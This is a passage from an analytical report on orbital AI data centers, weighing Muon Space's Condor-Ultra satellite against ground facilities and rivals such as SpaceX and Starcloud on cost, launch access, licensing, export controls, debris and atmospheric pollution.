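| Condor-Ultra, loaded, average power | 370 | $27–108 | $1.26 million per kW | $74,000 per kW |
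| Condor-Ultra, platform only, peak power | 75 | $133–533 | $255,000 per kW | $15,000 per kW |
| 100 kW variant, heavy | 69 | $145–580 | $235,000 per kW | $13,800 per kW |
| 100 kW variant, light | 36 | $278–1,111 | $122,000 per kW | $7,200 per kW |
| SpaceX's AI1, as claimed | 14 | $714–2,857 | $48,000 per kW | $2,800 per kW |

At the Falcon 9's list price, no version would match the cost of even the most expensive ground facilities. At $200 per kilogram, construction replaces launch as the main obstacle for most of them. Matching those facilities would then leave at most $333 per kilogram to build the present Condor-Ultra and $911 to build the light 100-kilowatt variant. Muon hasn't published a price, but the satellite in the SemiAnalysis example costs about $1.5 million without launch or chips. Judging by the launch bill, it weighs about a ton, so it costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram.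 To stay within the limits, Muon would have to build the light variant for about 40% less per kilogram than that, and the present model for nearly 80% less.

Turyshev's test leaves out the ground data center's electricity and the lifespan of its building. A satellite has no electricity bill, while a ground data center pays about $820 per kilowatt per year at the rates Nishball and colleagues assume, or about $6,600 over the eight years Muon lists for Condor-Ultra. But the building lasts around 15 years, so only about half its cost should be counted over those eight. With both corrections, the ground data center costs $11,900 to $27,900 per kilowatt, and Condor-Ultra's allowance becomes $159 to $372 per kilogram. The range is narrower, but the satellite still fails the test by a wide margin.

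Data links reduce the allowance further. For a satellite of 75 kilograms per kilowatt, each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on them lowers it by $13 per kilogram. Condor-Ultra would buy its connection from Starlink, and neither company has published the price. Turyshev gives an example of a satellite that exchanges 15 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing. At just under one cent per gigabyte, relaying that data would be equivalent to an upfront cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, which is the whole budget at the low end of the ground range. A satellite that only answered written questions would send far less data, so its operator could pay much more per gigabyte.

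### Free electricity doesn't save much

The argument for orbit starts with free solar power, but electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Nishball and colleagues divide the cost of running one chip for one hour in 2026 like this (the totals differ slightly because of rounding):

| Cost per chip per hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
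| Building and equipment, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total with spares and outages | $2.49 | $10.91 |

Under their assumptions, electricity costs about 18 cents per hour, or less than 8% of the ground total. A data center with free power would still cost about $2.19. In orbit, the operator avoids the 18 cents but pays $5.93 more for the facility. Operations don't get cheaper at first either, because the cost of a control center is spread over only a few small satellites. Nishball and colleagues expect that cost to fall to 15 cents per chip-hour by the mid-2030s as fleets grow.

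Higher financing costs alone cancel the saving on electricity. Lenders and investors want a higher return on an unproven technology, so the model uses a cost of capital of 15% a year in orbit and 10.3% on the ground. This makes nearly identical chips 19 cents an hour more expensive in orbit, slightly more than the electricity would have cost on the ground. The difference should disappear if orbital data centers become routine, which the model assumes will take about ten years.

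The cost of chips also limits how much anyone could save by moving to orbit in the long run. In Forethought's cheapest ground case, chips make up 70% of the cost, so orbit would be only 30% cheaper even if the satellites, launches and power were free. Forethought's most optimistic orbital case saves 18%. Its middle case saves 5%, and a slightly higher failure rate or launch price could easily erase that 5%.

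### Lifetime, aging and idle chips

An operator also has less time to recover the cost of a satellite than of a building. Nishball and colleagues assume five years for an orbital facility and fifteen for one on the ground, which is why an orbital facility that costs eight times as much to build costs 17 times as much per hour.

Condor-Ultra's longer life should help. Turyshev's formula for the computing a satellite delivers assumes that a constant share of the fleet fails each year. If that share is 10%, a satellite designed for eight years delivers 40% more computing on average than one designed for five, for the same launch.

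The satellite's computing loses value, though, as better chips appear on the ground. If chips improve by 20% a year, as in Turyshev's example, the extra three years add only 17% to the value of the work. Chips on the ground also age, but their owner can replace them without replacing the building.

Idle time would be a bigger problem for the satellite Muon has specified. Its payload averages only 5 kilowatts, so a customer who installed enough chips for the 20-kilowatt peak could run them just a quarter of the time. The chips alone would then cost about $8 per working hour, more than three times the total cost on the ground. A customer who installed only enough chips for 5 kilowatts could run them all the time, but would have to pay for 370 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt.

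Earth's shadow has a similar but smaller effect. If the operator switched them off in the shadow, for 37% of each orbit, the chips would cost $3.17 per working hour, which is still more than a complete service costs on the ground.

### Would buyers pay more to get power sooner?

Companies might accept a higher price for computing in orbit if they can't get power on the ground. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip developer Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't have to be cheaper than data centers on the ground. "It just needs to be faster," he said. He thinks generators now take so long to arrive that some companies couldn't switch on their chips even if they got them for free.

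There is good evidence for the shortage. According to Nishball and colleagues, the spare generating capacity of American grids, beyond peak demand and required reserves, fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025. They expect a shortfall to begin in 2027 and reach about 40 gigawatts by 2030. They also estimate that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt.

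In the SemiAnalysis example, however, the satellite and its launch cost about $89,000 per kilowatt more than the ground facility. At $2,000 to $2,500 for each half-year saved, the orbital data center would have to be ready about 20 years earlier to make up the difference.

At current prices, even a buyer with no hope of getting power on the ground would lose money running chips in orbit. Large AI data centers earn about $12 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt each year, according to Nishball and colleagues, or $2.60 to $2.80 per chip-hour for the chips in their example. Running the same chip in orbit costs $8.64 an hour, or $10.91 with spares and outages. The price of computing would have to at least triple for orbit to break even, and at that price developers could also afford much more expensive ways of getting power on the ground.

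Some data centers already generate their own power on site. Nishball and colleagues compare the situation to the 1970s, when people feared that oil was about to run out, but higher prices made it worth drilling in harder places. On-site power costs $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, and grid power in some large American markets already costs around $150. Data centers with their own power cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million for those on the grid.

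In the SemiAnalysis example, paying $170 per megawatt-hour for electricity instead of $87 would add 17 cents to each chip-hour, and a facility costing $20 million per megawatt would add about 22 cents. Together, these would raise the cost on the ground from $2.37 to $2.76 per chip-hour, less than a third of the cost in orbit.

On-site generation has limits, because the biggest turbine makers have little left to sell before 2030 and a gas plant needs an air-quality permit. But developers can choose among six or seven kinds of equipment with separate suppliers. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site plants to power half of the new AI capacity added in 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. They count 26 gigawatts of confirmed projects by the end of 2030.

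The scarcity argument could become much stronger in the 2030s. Nishball and colleagues also model a scenario where regulation and local opposition make new data centers on the ground hard to build after 2028, while chip factories keep expanding. Ground costs then rise well above $20 million per megawatt, and orbital costs come close to matching them by the early 2030s. This result requires both the limits on construction and the growth in chip production at the same time.

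Condor-Ultra would also have to supply power sooner than a grid connection would. Even at Muon's planned rate of 500 satellites a year, a customer who wanted 100 megawatts of peak power from the first version would wait ten years, compared with roughly seven in northern Virginia's grid queue. The first satellites would also reach the end of their eight-year lives before the last ones launched. The 100-kilowatt variant could supply that much power after two years of full production, but Muon hasn't announced when that production would start.

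## Who would buy Condor-Ultra when SpaceX and others build their own?

The most likely early buyers are communications companies and defense agencies, because they need satellites for work that can't be done from the ground. The companies with the biggest plans for computing in orbit, above all SpaceX, intend to build their own satellites. To compete with SpaceX, Muon would also need SpaceX's rockets, laser terminals and internet network.

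### Buying a satellite or building one

Muon is betting that most companies that want a satellite fleet will buy a finished platform and pay someone else to operate it. Smirin told SpaceNews that as the market matures, Muon's in-house production "will prove more compelling than every operator bearing the full cost and complexity" of starting from scratch. SpaceX, Starcloud and another startup, Cowboy Space, instead plan to build their own satellites and, like Muon, point to the benefits of in-house production.

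Whether a company does better to buy satellites or build its own depends mainly on the size of its fleet. Suppose it would have to spend $200 million to design and test its own satellite. In a fleet of 20, that adds $10 million to the cost of each, about twice what it would cost to launch a Condor-Ultra at the Falcon 9's list price. In a fleet of 2,000, it adds only $100,000, and the company avoids paying a supplier's profit on every satellite.

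Communications companies have mostly followed this logic. Iridium bought its 81 second-generation satellites from Thales Alenia Space, and Telesat ordered 198 from MDA. OneWeb, with around 650, shared a factory with Airbus. SpaceX and Amazon, which both want thousands, build their own. Muon offers Condor-Ultra for networks of "hundreds to thousands" of satellites, and companies at the upper end of that range have so far preferred to build their own.

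This is a problem for the data center version. Matching the power of one typical AI data center would take a thousand 100-kilowatt satellites. A customer that wanted to replace data centers on the ground would soon need enough satellites to justify building its own factory.

A company that builds its own satellite can also leave out parts that computing doesn't need. Starcloud-3, the large satellite Starcloud wants to launch on Starship, would supply 200 kilowatts and weigh three tons, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation*. That is 15 kilograms per kilowatt, a fifth of Condor-Ultra's 75. Starcloud hasn't built it yet, and 15 is less than half the lowest figure in Turyshev's model, so the real figure may be higher. Still, it will be hard to get close to 15 with a platform that also has to carry large antennas.

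Muon Space argues that controlling more of the satellite reduces recurring costs, and calls this "a requirement" for operators who want to deploy fleets cheaply. That is a good reason to prefer Muon to a manufacturer that buys most of its parts, but also for a large operator to make the whole satellite itself.

Muon can more convincingly promise to save customers time and trouble. An AI company that bought a fleet wouldn't have to hire satellite engineers or set up a control center. It's less clear how much time the company would save, since Starcloud was founded in 2024 and had a satellite in orbit by November 2025, although its 60-kilogram test satellite was far easier to build than a Condor-Ultra.

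Companies that could build their own satellites sometimes buy them for a trial. Boyle (2026) reports in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that a Firefly Aerospace spacecraft will carry a prototype Starcloud data center to the Moon in 2028. Google chose the satellite company Planet as its partner for the first two satellites of Project Suncatcher. Developing a new spacecraft for one or two flights makes little sense, so Muon has a good chance of winning such orders, but they are small.

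### Where the rivals stand

By early December 2026, Starcloud was the only company in the table to have flown a large data center chip:

| Satellite | Power | First launch | Flown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon's Condor-Ultra | 20 kW peak, 5 kW average; up to 100 kW later | 2028 at the earliest | 11 smaller Muon satellites |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 150 kW peak, 120 kW average; higher in recent reports | Late 2027 | No AI1, but thousands of Starlink satellites |
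| Starcloud-1 | Enough for one H100, which uses up to 0.7 kW | November 2025 | Yes |
| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW | 2027 | No |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | Waiting for Starship | No |
| Google's Suncatcher prototypes | Not published | Early 2027 | No |

SpaceX has probably enlarged its AI1 design, since average power and radiator area have both risen by roughly 45%. SpaceX lists 120 kilowatts on average, 150 at peak and a wingspan of 70 meters. In August, Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) gave 175 kilowatts on average, 250 at peak and a wingspan of 75 meters. The radiators have grown from the 110 square meters reported earlier to about 158 in Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*.

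If the higher figures are right, each of AI1's 72 GPUs gets about 2.4 kilowatts on average, rather than the 1.67 implied by the older figure. At that rate, 20 kilowatts would run eight GPUs, compared with ten under the rule of thumb.

The launch date has also changed. SpaceX once planned prototypes for early 2027. In its stock market filing, it said deployment could start "as early as 2028", but executives told investors to expect demonstrations by late 2027, according to Awesome Capital's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026). Musk now says the first AI1 will launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with a larger deployment in 2028.

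SpaceX is building a factory for these satellites in Bastrop, Texas, and says it could start producing and launching thousands of them as soon as late 2027. That seems too early for mass production, since the first satellite would barely have flown. But SpaceX has much more experience than Muon mass-producing satellites, and describes AI1 as simpler than the Starlink satellites it already makes.

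SpaceX also has far more money than Muon. Its chief financial officer expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026 (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That is at least 140 times Muon's August funding round, though much of it will go to data centers on the ground.

In its filing, SpaceX called itself the only company with a commercially viable path to large-scale AI computing in orbit. It was selling shares, so it had strong reasons to say this. As of August it hadn't named a customer for that computing, but it may not need one at first, because its own AI business could use the satellites.

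Starcloud has not yet launched its Starcloud-2 satellite. In March, it planned to do so in October 2026, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers*. By August, it had instead booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared flights in 2027, Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*. Together, the two satellites would supply 16 kilowatts, less than the peak power of one Condor-Ultra.

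In the longer term, Starcloud plans to have 88,000 satellites with a total of 20 gigawatts, or about 227 kilowatts each. It has raised $450 million since 2024, slightly more than Muon has raised since 2021. Starcloud (2026) says it is setting up production lines for Starcloud-3 in a new factory in Woodinville, Washington, and will spend part of its latest funding round on future launches. Dina points out that Starcloud hasn't been able to secure those launches yet. One of Starcloud's competitors has raised $275 million to build its own rocket.

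**Google and Blue Origin.** Google wants to use the two Suncatcher prototypes to test its AI chips and the laser links between satellites. It has booked a heavy rocket from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, for a later stage. Reuters' *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (2026) lists Bezos's companies among those racing to move data centers into space.

Blue Origin is the only other company here with its own large rocket, so, like SpaceX, it could launch its own computing satellites. However, its New Glenn rocket was grounded in September, according to *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026). Blue Origin hopes to launch a larger version more than 100 times a year but has not said when it will reach that rate.

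Cowboy Space and Sierra Space both plan to use Nvidia's Space-1 module, Via Satellite reported in June, so access to Nvidia's hardware doesn't set Muon apart. Cowboy Space would put the module in its own satellites. Sierra Space is closer to a direct competitor because, like Muon, it sells spacecraft to other companies. A customer who wanted to buy a computing platform could ask both Sierra Space and Muon for a price.

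### Depending on a competitor

SpaceX would launch most Condor-Ultras, supply their laser terminals and carry their data. It also sells AI computing, which has become its largest business. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. That was just over half of its total revenue of $14.6 billion.

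Launch is a much smaller business. It brought in $962 million of SpaceX's $7.8 billion in second-quarter revenue, according to Payload's *SpaceX Reports Q2 Earnings*, or about 12%. Losing outside launch customers would therefore hurt SpaceX less than it once would have.

#### Rockets

Muon presents the Falcon 9 as an alternative to Starship, but SpaceX has stopped accepting Falcon 9 bookings for flights after 2028, according to *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026). At a space business conference in Paris in September, executives told Foust privately that commercial customers could, in practice, already no longer buy a Falcon 9 flight.

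If Muon or its customer reserved a Falcon 9 early enough, the first Condor-Ultra could still fly on one in 2028. Without a reservation, or if delivery slips into 2029, it would have to use Starship, Neutron or another rocket. Smirin told Payload in June that the design had to work with different launch paths, a flexibility that now looks more necessary.

Condor-Ultra's flat shape gives it an advantage. Foust notes that Starship will at first release satellites through a narrow slot, which works for flat satellites but not for most traditional ones. Muon could use this first version while other satellite makers wait for one with a larger door.

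Condor-Ultra would still need a place on a flight. AI1 is too big for the Falcon 9, so SpaceX needs Starship for Starmind as well as its new Starlink satellites and NASA's Moon missions.

#### Laser terminals and the Starlink network

Muon Space's specifications suggest that Condor-Ultra relies heavily on Starlink to send data to the ground. They list its daily downlink as "5 / 200 TB/day" without explaining the two numbers. The higher figure fits Starlink, since a 25-gigabit-per-second link running all day would carry 270 terabytes. The lower one fits ordinary radio links to ground stations. If that reading is right, Condor-Ultra could send down only a fortieth as much data without Starlink.

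Five terabytes a day would be plenty for text, but the satellite would have to wait until it passed over a ground station to send its answers, so it couldn't run a chatbot. It could process batches of documents, or relay its data through other Condor-Ultras if enough were in orbit.

A customer would also depend on Starlink for longer than on SpaceX's rockets, because it pays for a launch once but would need the network for the satellite's whole life. Muon could buy laser terminals from another manufacturer, but those terminals would have to connect to a different network, and no other network is close to Starlink's size.

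#### How SpaceX has treated its rivals

SpaceX has a good record of selling launches to competitors. It began launching satellites for OneWeb in 2022, after OneWeb lost access to Russian rockets, and in 2025 it launched three batches for Amazon's internet network. Both networks compete with SpaceX's Starlink. Portal Space Systems is chartering a Falcon 9 that is due to carry ten data-relay satellites from Kepler Communications.

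SpaceX also does business with competitors in AI. Gerut mentions reported computing deals with Anthropic and Google, whose models compete directly with SpaceX's Grok. Dina reports that SpaceX is selling Starcloud more than 50 laser terminals, even though Starcloud is planning 88,000 satellites that would compete with Starmind.

SpaceX has good business reasons to launch competitors' satellites and sell them terminals. It profits from each launch and terminal, then keeps earning money from the data if the satellites succeed. Even if they fail, it has already been paid for the launch. Refusing to launch rivals could also prompt an antitrust investigation, which would be serious for a company that relies on government contracts and licenses.

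But most of this evidence comes from the Falcon 9, which SpaceX could fly often enough to serve everyone. Starship flights will be scarce for some time, and each one SpaceX sells is one it can't use for its own satellites. A rough calculation shows what that could mean for Muon:

1. Suppose a Starship can carry 26 AI1 satellites, the same number as it has carried of the Starlink V3. With 72 GPUs each, they would have 1,872 GPUs and could sell about 16 million chip-hours a year.
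2. At the figures Nishball and colleagues give, each chip-hour earns about $2.70. Chips and servers cost $1.81 of that, and operations could eventually cost 15 cents. That leaves roughly $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years.
3. The satellites would weigh about 50 tons. If SpaceX could build them for $500 per kilogram, they would cost $25 million, so using the flight for Starmind would be worth about $35 million.
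4. To earn the same $35 million by launching 26 loaded Condor-Ultras, SpaceX would have to charge about $730 per kilogram.

That is several times the $120 to $185 at which orbital data centers could match the cost of those on the ground, according to Forethought's model. If SpaceX's satellites instead cost $1,500 per kilogram, as in the SemiAnalysis example, their total cost would exceed the whole $60 million, and SpaceX would do better to sell the flight.

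The calculation leaves out chip failures and assumes that prices don't change. But it suggests that the more profitable Starmind becomes, the less reason SpaceX has to sell flights cheaply. That would change only once Starship flew often enough to have spare capacity.

SpaceX will therefore probably sell to Muon's customers. A high price or a long wait is a bigger risk for them than a refusal.

### Who might buy first?

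A data center on the ground can't replace Condor-Ultra for buyers who need to reach a ship, watch a coastline or test a chip in orbit. Buyers who want cheap computing will do better with a ground data center for years.

**Communications companies** are the best prospects. Smirin has said that the first Condor-Ultra is for a communications company, and Hubble Network's plan for 60 of the smaller XL satellites shows that such a company will trust Muon with a whole fleet. These customers don't need computing in orbit to be as cheap as on the ground, because they sell coverage where ground networks don't reach.

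They have to compete with Starlink, which already connects ordinary phones, homes and ships. A competitor might hesitate to send its customers' data through Starlink, and would then have to rely on its own ground stations. It would also worry about launches. The head of Space Norway Satcom, which has used SpaceX's Falcon 9, told the conference in Paris that losing that rocket would be "very undesirable".

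**Defense agencies** are nearly as promising. Sierra Nevada Corporation already has three Muon satellites that locate radio transmitters, and Muon lists surveillance with instruments such as radar among Condor-Ultra's main uses. There is also some demand for computing, since Starcloud-2's customers will include American government agencies. That demand is small so far, as the two satellites could run about eight GPUs between them.

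A defense agency can pay more than the price of computing on the ground if it gets an answer sooner or avoids relying on a ground station that an enemy could attack. It may also find a rocket more easily, because SpaceX told investors that the Falcon 9 would remain available for national security payloads. A military Condor-Ultra might be able to fly on one after commercial customers no longer could.

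**Companies that photograph or measure the Earth** want computers on their satellites. Planet was among the companies already working with Nvidia in March, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026). Nvidia argues that satellites collect more data than they can analyze on board. The price of each calculation matters little to these customers if computing in orbit gets a fire warning out faster.

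Most Earth-observation companies need far less power than Condor-Ultra supplies. The computing modules Planet uses draw tens of watts, while Condor-Ultra provides 20,000 at peak. Planet also builds its own satellites. For Muon's existing customers in this field, such as Hydrosat and Earth Fire Alliance, staying with Muon's smaller platforms would make more sense. A company with a large radar is the exception, because the radar itself needs thousands of watts.

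**Governments that want computing under their own control** have shown much less interest. European countries are funding IRIS², a secure communications network, so they will pay for independence in space. But no government has publicly ordered a Condor-Ultra for computing, and it's hard to see why one would, since a data center on its own territory could give it more control at a lower price. With Condor-Ultra, a foreign government would depend on American companies for the satellite, its chips and probably its launch and data links.

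China has its own 12-satellite computing fleet, but it isn't a realistic customer for an American company that also works for defense agencies.

**Hyperscalers and other data center companies** are already paying for trials. Google has two Suncatcher prototypes. Amazon plans to fly hardware from its cloud business, AWS, on Starcloud-2, and the data center developer Crusoe is an early Starcloud customer. A trial can cost more than computing on the ground because the company is paying to learn whether its chips survive and its software works in orbit. Muon's feasibility studies with hyperscalers could lead to a similar order.

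Muon would face competition even for trials. SpaceX says AI1 can carry computing modules from any supplier, so a company with its own chips might be able to fly them on Starmind instead of buying a satellite. Google is reportedly already a customer of SpaceX's data centers on the ground. A hyperscaler that doesn't want to rely on SpaceX could choose Muon, but it would also need a non-SpaceX rocket and network to be fully independent. Google's booking with Blue Origin would provide the rocket.

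Once a hyperscaler has learned what it needs from a trial, it would order a fleet of hundreds of satellites only if they could compete on price with data centers on the ground, or if it could no longer get power for new data centers there. An order that large would also be enough for it to consider building the satellites itself.

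## Which rules and hazards would apply to computing in orbit?

An American operator of Condor-Ultras would need federal approval to launch them and use their radios, and would have to plan for their disposal. No American agency limits how bright a commercial satellite may be or how much metal it may leave in the upper atmosphere when it burns up. Dyer, who has called space "remarkably unregulated", is right that there are no neighbors to object but wrong that operators need no permits.

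### The approvals an American operator needs

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radios on commercial satellites and asks operators how they will avoid collisions and dispose of the satellites. In 2022 it decided to give operators five years, instead of 25, to remove a satellite from low orbit after its mission ends.

In July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules with a shorter set, part 100. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said companies need rules that let them operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites" (FCC (2026)). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that applications that meet set criteria now count as acceptable from the start. The package also adds a requirement that operators share tracking data so that others can see where their satellites are.

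A Condor-Ultra built for communications would be harder to license, because it would need radio frequencies to reach its customers and other operators already use most of the good ones. A computing version could send nearly all its data by laser, which requires no radio license, but it would still need a small amount of spectrum for commands and emergencies.

The FCC then files the system with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use. Other countries can object if they expect interference, and the two sides then negotiate. The earlier filing generally takes priority. The operator has seven years to start using the frequencies. After that, a large fleet must reach 10% of its planned size within two years, half within five and full size within seven.

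SpaceX, not Muon, would apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the launch license, but the FAA also checks that the payload doesn't endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy. A Condor-Ultra with a camera or radar aimed at the Earth would also need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

Current site approvals allow a total of 145 Starship launches a year, according to Forethought. At 26 satellites per flight, those launches could carry 3,770 Condor-Ultras a year, far more than Muon could build. SpaceX would need 265 years at that rate to launch a million satellites of its own. Forethought thinks the government will more likely than not raise the limit, because two executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to drop or speed up environmental reviews of launches. A later administration could be less helpful.

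These approvals are real work, but a company goes through most of them once for a whole fleet.

### Whose law applies in orbit?

Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives "jurisdiction and control" over a satellite to the country that registers it. That country must be a launching state, which means it launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If an American company launched a Condor-Ultra from Texas, the United States would register it and American law would apply on board. If a French company bought the satellite, France and the United States would both be launching states and would have to agree on which one registered it.

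Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage to other countries.

Dyer has argued that orbit's detachment from local jurisdictions could attract multinational companies and governments. Computing there would free them from county planning boards, but not from a national government or their customers' governments. For example, the European Union's AI Act covers AI models that companies offer in Europe, wherever the computers are.

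Forethought still expects AI developers to find "jurisdictional ambiguities" they could exploit, and some do exist. A company could have its satellites registered in a country with lax supervision, much as shipowners choose a convenient flag. The satellite's operator, the owner of the chips and the company running a model on them could also be in three different countries. And if someone sells a satellite that is already in orbit, the treaty provides no clear way to transfer it to the register of a country that had no part in the launch.

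It is also unclear which agency, if any, is responsible for regulating the computing itself. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, orbital data centers raise questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond radio. An executive order directed the Department of Commerce to study how to regulate new kinds of space activity, and Congress has been trying to pass a law on the subject for nearly a decade.

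### Export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, above all to China. Under the Commerce Department's rules, launching an item into space is not an export, so an American company can launch Nvidia chips into orbit from Texas without an export license for them. Shipping the satellite to a foreign launch site would be an export. So would transferring its ownership, control or registration to someone in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the satellite stayed in orbit.

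Renting out the chips is harder to control. The Commerce Department has not generally treated remote access to a computer as an export of the chips inside it. In May 2025 it warned that a provider might need a license if it knew a customer would train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an embargoed country. The same gap exists for data centers on the ground, so moving to orbit wouldn't widen it much. Smuggling would become harder, since nobody can remove a chip from an orbiting satellite and ship it to China.

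### The million-satellite application

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites for Starmind. The FCC (2026) asked for public comments by 6 March and approved the application on 25 November.

The FCC attached conditions to its approval of SpaceX's constellation. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use its radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control, and must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference. The satellites must stay at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, although SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has retired, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

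The deadlines are generous, since SpaceX could hold the license for seven years before it had to put up a satellite. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, 10% of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The ITU uses the same intervals.

Other companies have applied too. In March, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) mentioned plans for 88,000 satellites from Starcloud and 51,000 from Blue Origin. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with such plans. Five are American, and the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX.

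Amazon and Viasat, which run competing satellite networks, objected, citing interference, congestion and debris. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significantly limiting when anyone could launch. This is a fair answer at that scale, but the application was for a hundred times as many satellites.

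SpaceX dismissed its competitors' collision analyses as "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) wrongly complained that SpaceX had used the phrase for environmental concerns. SpaceX told astronomers and environmental groups that it took their concerns seriously, and promised to start with far fewer satellites and measure the effects.

SpaceX opposed an environmental review of its application by the FCC. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions, and three environmental lawyers wrote to the FCC about how the law applies to this application (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026, *Comment*). SpaceX argued that the law excludes decisions whose effects lie entirely outside American jurisdiction, and that the effects of satellite operations do. This argument is weak on re-entry, because some of the metal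 from a burning satellite ends up in the air above the United States.

On 30 September, before it ruled on Starmind, the FCC voted to exempt space activities from NEPA environmental reviews, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (SatNews, 2026) also reports the vote. In its November decision on Starmind, the FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact.

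Muon's customers would benefit from the same exemption. A fleet of a few hundred Condor-Ultras should also be much less controversial than a million satellites.

### Collisions

The best sunlight is in a narrow range of orbits, and SpaceX plans to use much of that range. In the sample layout in its filing, about half of the million satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits, in two bands centered near altitudes of 725 and 985 kilometers. Both bands are within the 475 to 1,100 kilometers that Muon lists for Condor-Ultra.

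In the lower band, SpaceX would put 11,131 satellites in each orbit. An orbit at that altitude is about 44,600 kilometers long, so the satellites would be 4 kilometers apart. SpaceX would stack 22 of these rings within a 37-kilometer range of altitudes. Satellites in a ring move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so working satellites can easily stay apart. The operator of a Condor-Ultra data center would have to choose an altitude that avoided the rings, and a satellite climbing past them would have to time its crossings carefully. The final layout may differ from this sample.

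The volume a satellite system occupies is a poor measure of collision risk. SpaceX says its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The arithmetic is correct for the sample of 1,544 orbits, with each counted as a tube one kilometer across. But satellites in differently tilted orbits cross each other's paths at several kilometers per second, and doubling the number of satellites roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

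SpaceX reported in March that only one of its Starlink satellites in orbit was inactive. Forethought counts no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 Starlink satellite-years (one satellite-year is one satellite working for one year), so the true rate is probably below one failure in 9,000 satellite-years. A thousand Condor-Ultras would add up to 8,000 satellite-years over their eight-year lives, so at Starlink's rate they would probably lose no more than one satellite to debris.

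Condor-Ultra could face a greater debris hazard than Starlink. Most Starlink satellites fly around 550 kilometers or lower, while Forethought calls sun-synchronous orbits some of the most debris-ridden. A data center version would also be a large target, with 113 square meters of solar panels. Accidents are another danger. In December 2025 a Starlink satellite had an accident at 418 kilometers and released a small amount of debris, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). SpaceX has been lowering satellites from about 550 to 480 kilometers this year to improve safety.

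Lower orbits are safer partly because drag from the thin air removes dead satellites sooner. A dead satellite at 500 kilometers usually falls within several years, but one at 1,100 kilometers can stay up for centuries. If 1% of a thousand Condor-Ultras died at the top of Muon's altitude range, ten objects of nearly two tons each would stay there, unable to steer. A collision between two of them could produce thousands of fragments. In the worst case, further collisions would create fragments faster than drag removes them, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome.

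Satellites must also maneuver regularly to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, about 35 to 40 each. At that rate, a thousand Condor-Ultras would make up to 40,000 a year. Software can handle this only if other operators share accurate positions, which is why the FCC's new data-sharing requirement matters.

### Metal in the upper atmosphere

A re-entering satellite burns up about 50 to 80 kilometers above the ground. Some of its aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which can take decades to sink to the ozone layer. There they could speed up the reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone.

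*Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles that aircraft sampled in the stratosphere. Nobody yet knows how much harm these metals do.

Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations*, modeled the amounts. They calculated that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide. If a 1,500-kilogram Condor-Ultra has a similar share of aluminum, it would leave about 180. The table assumes that operators replace each satellite after eight years:

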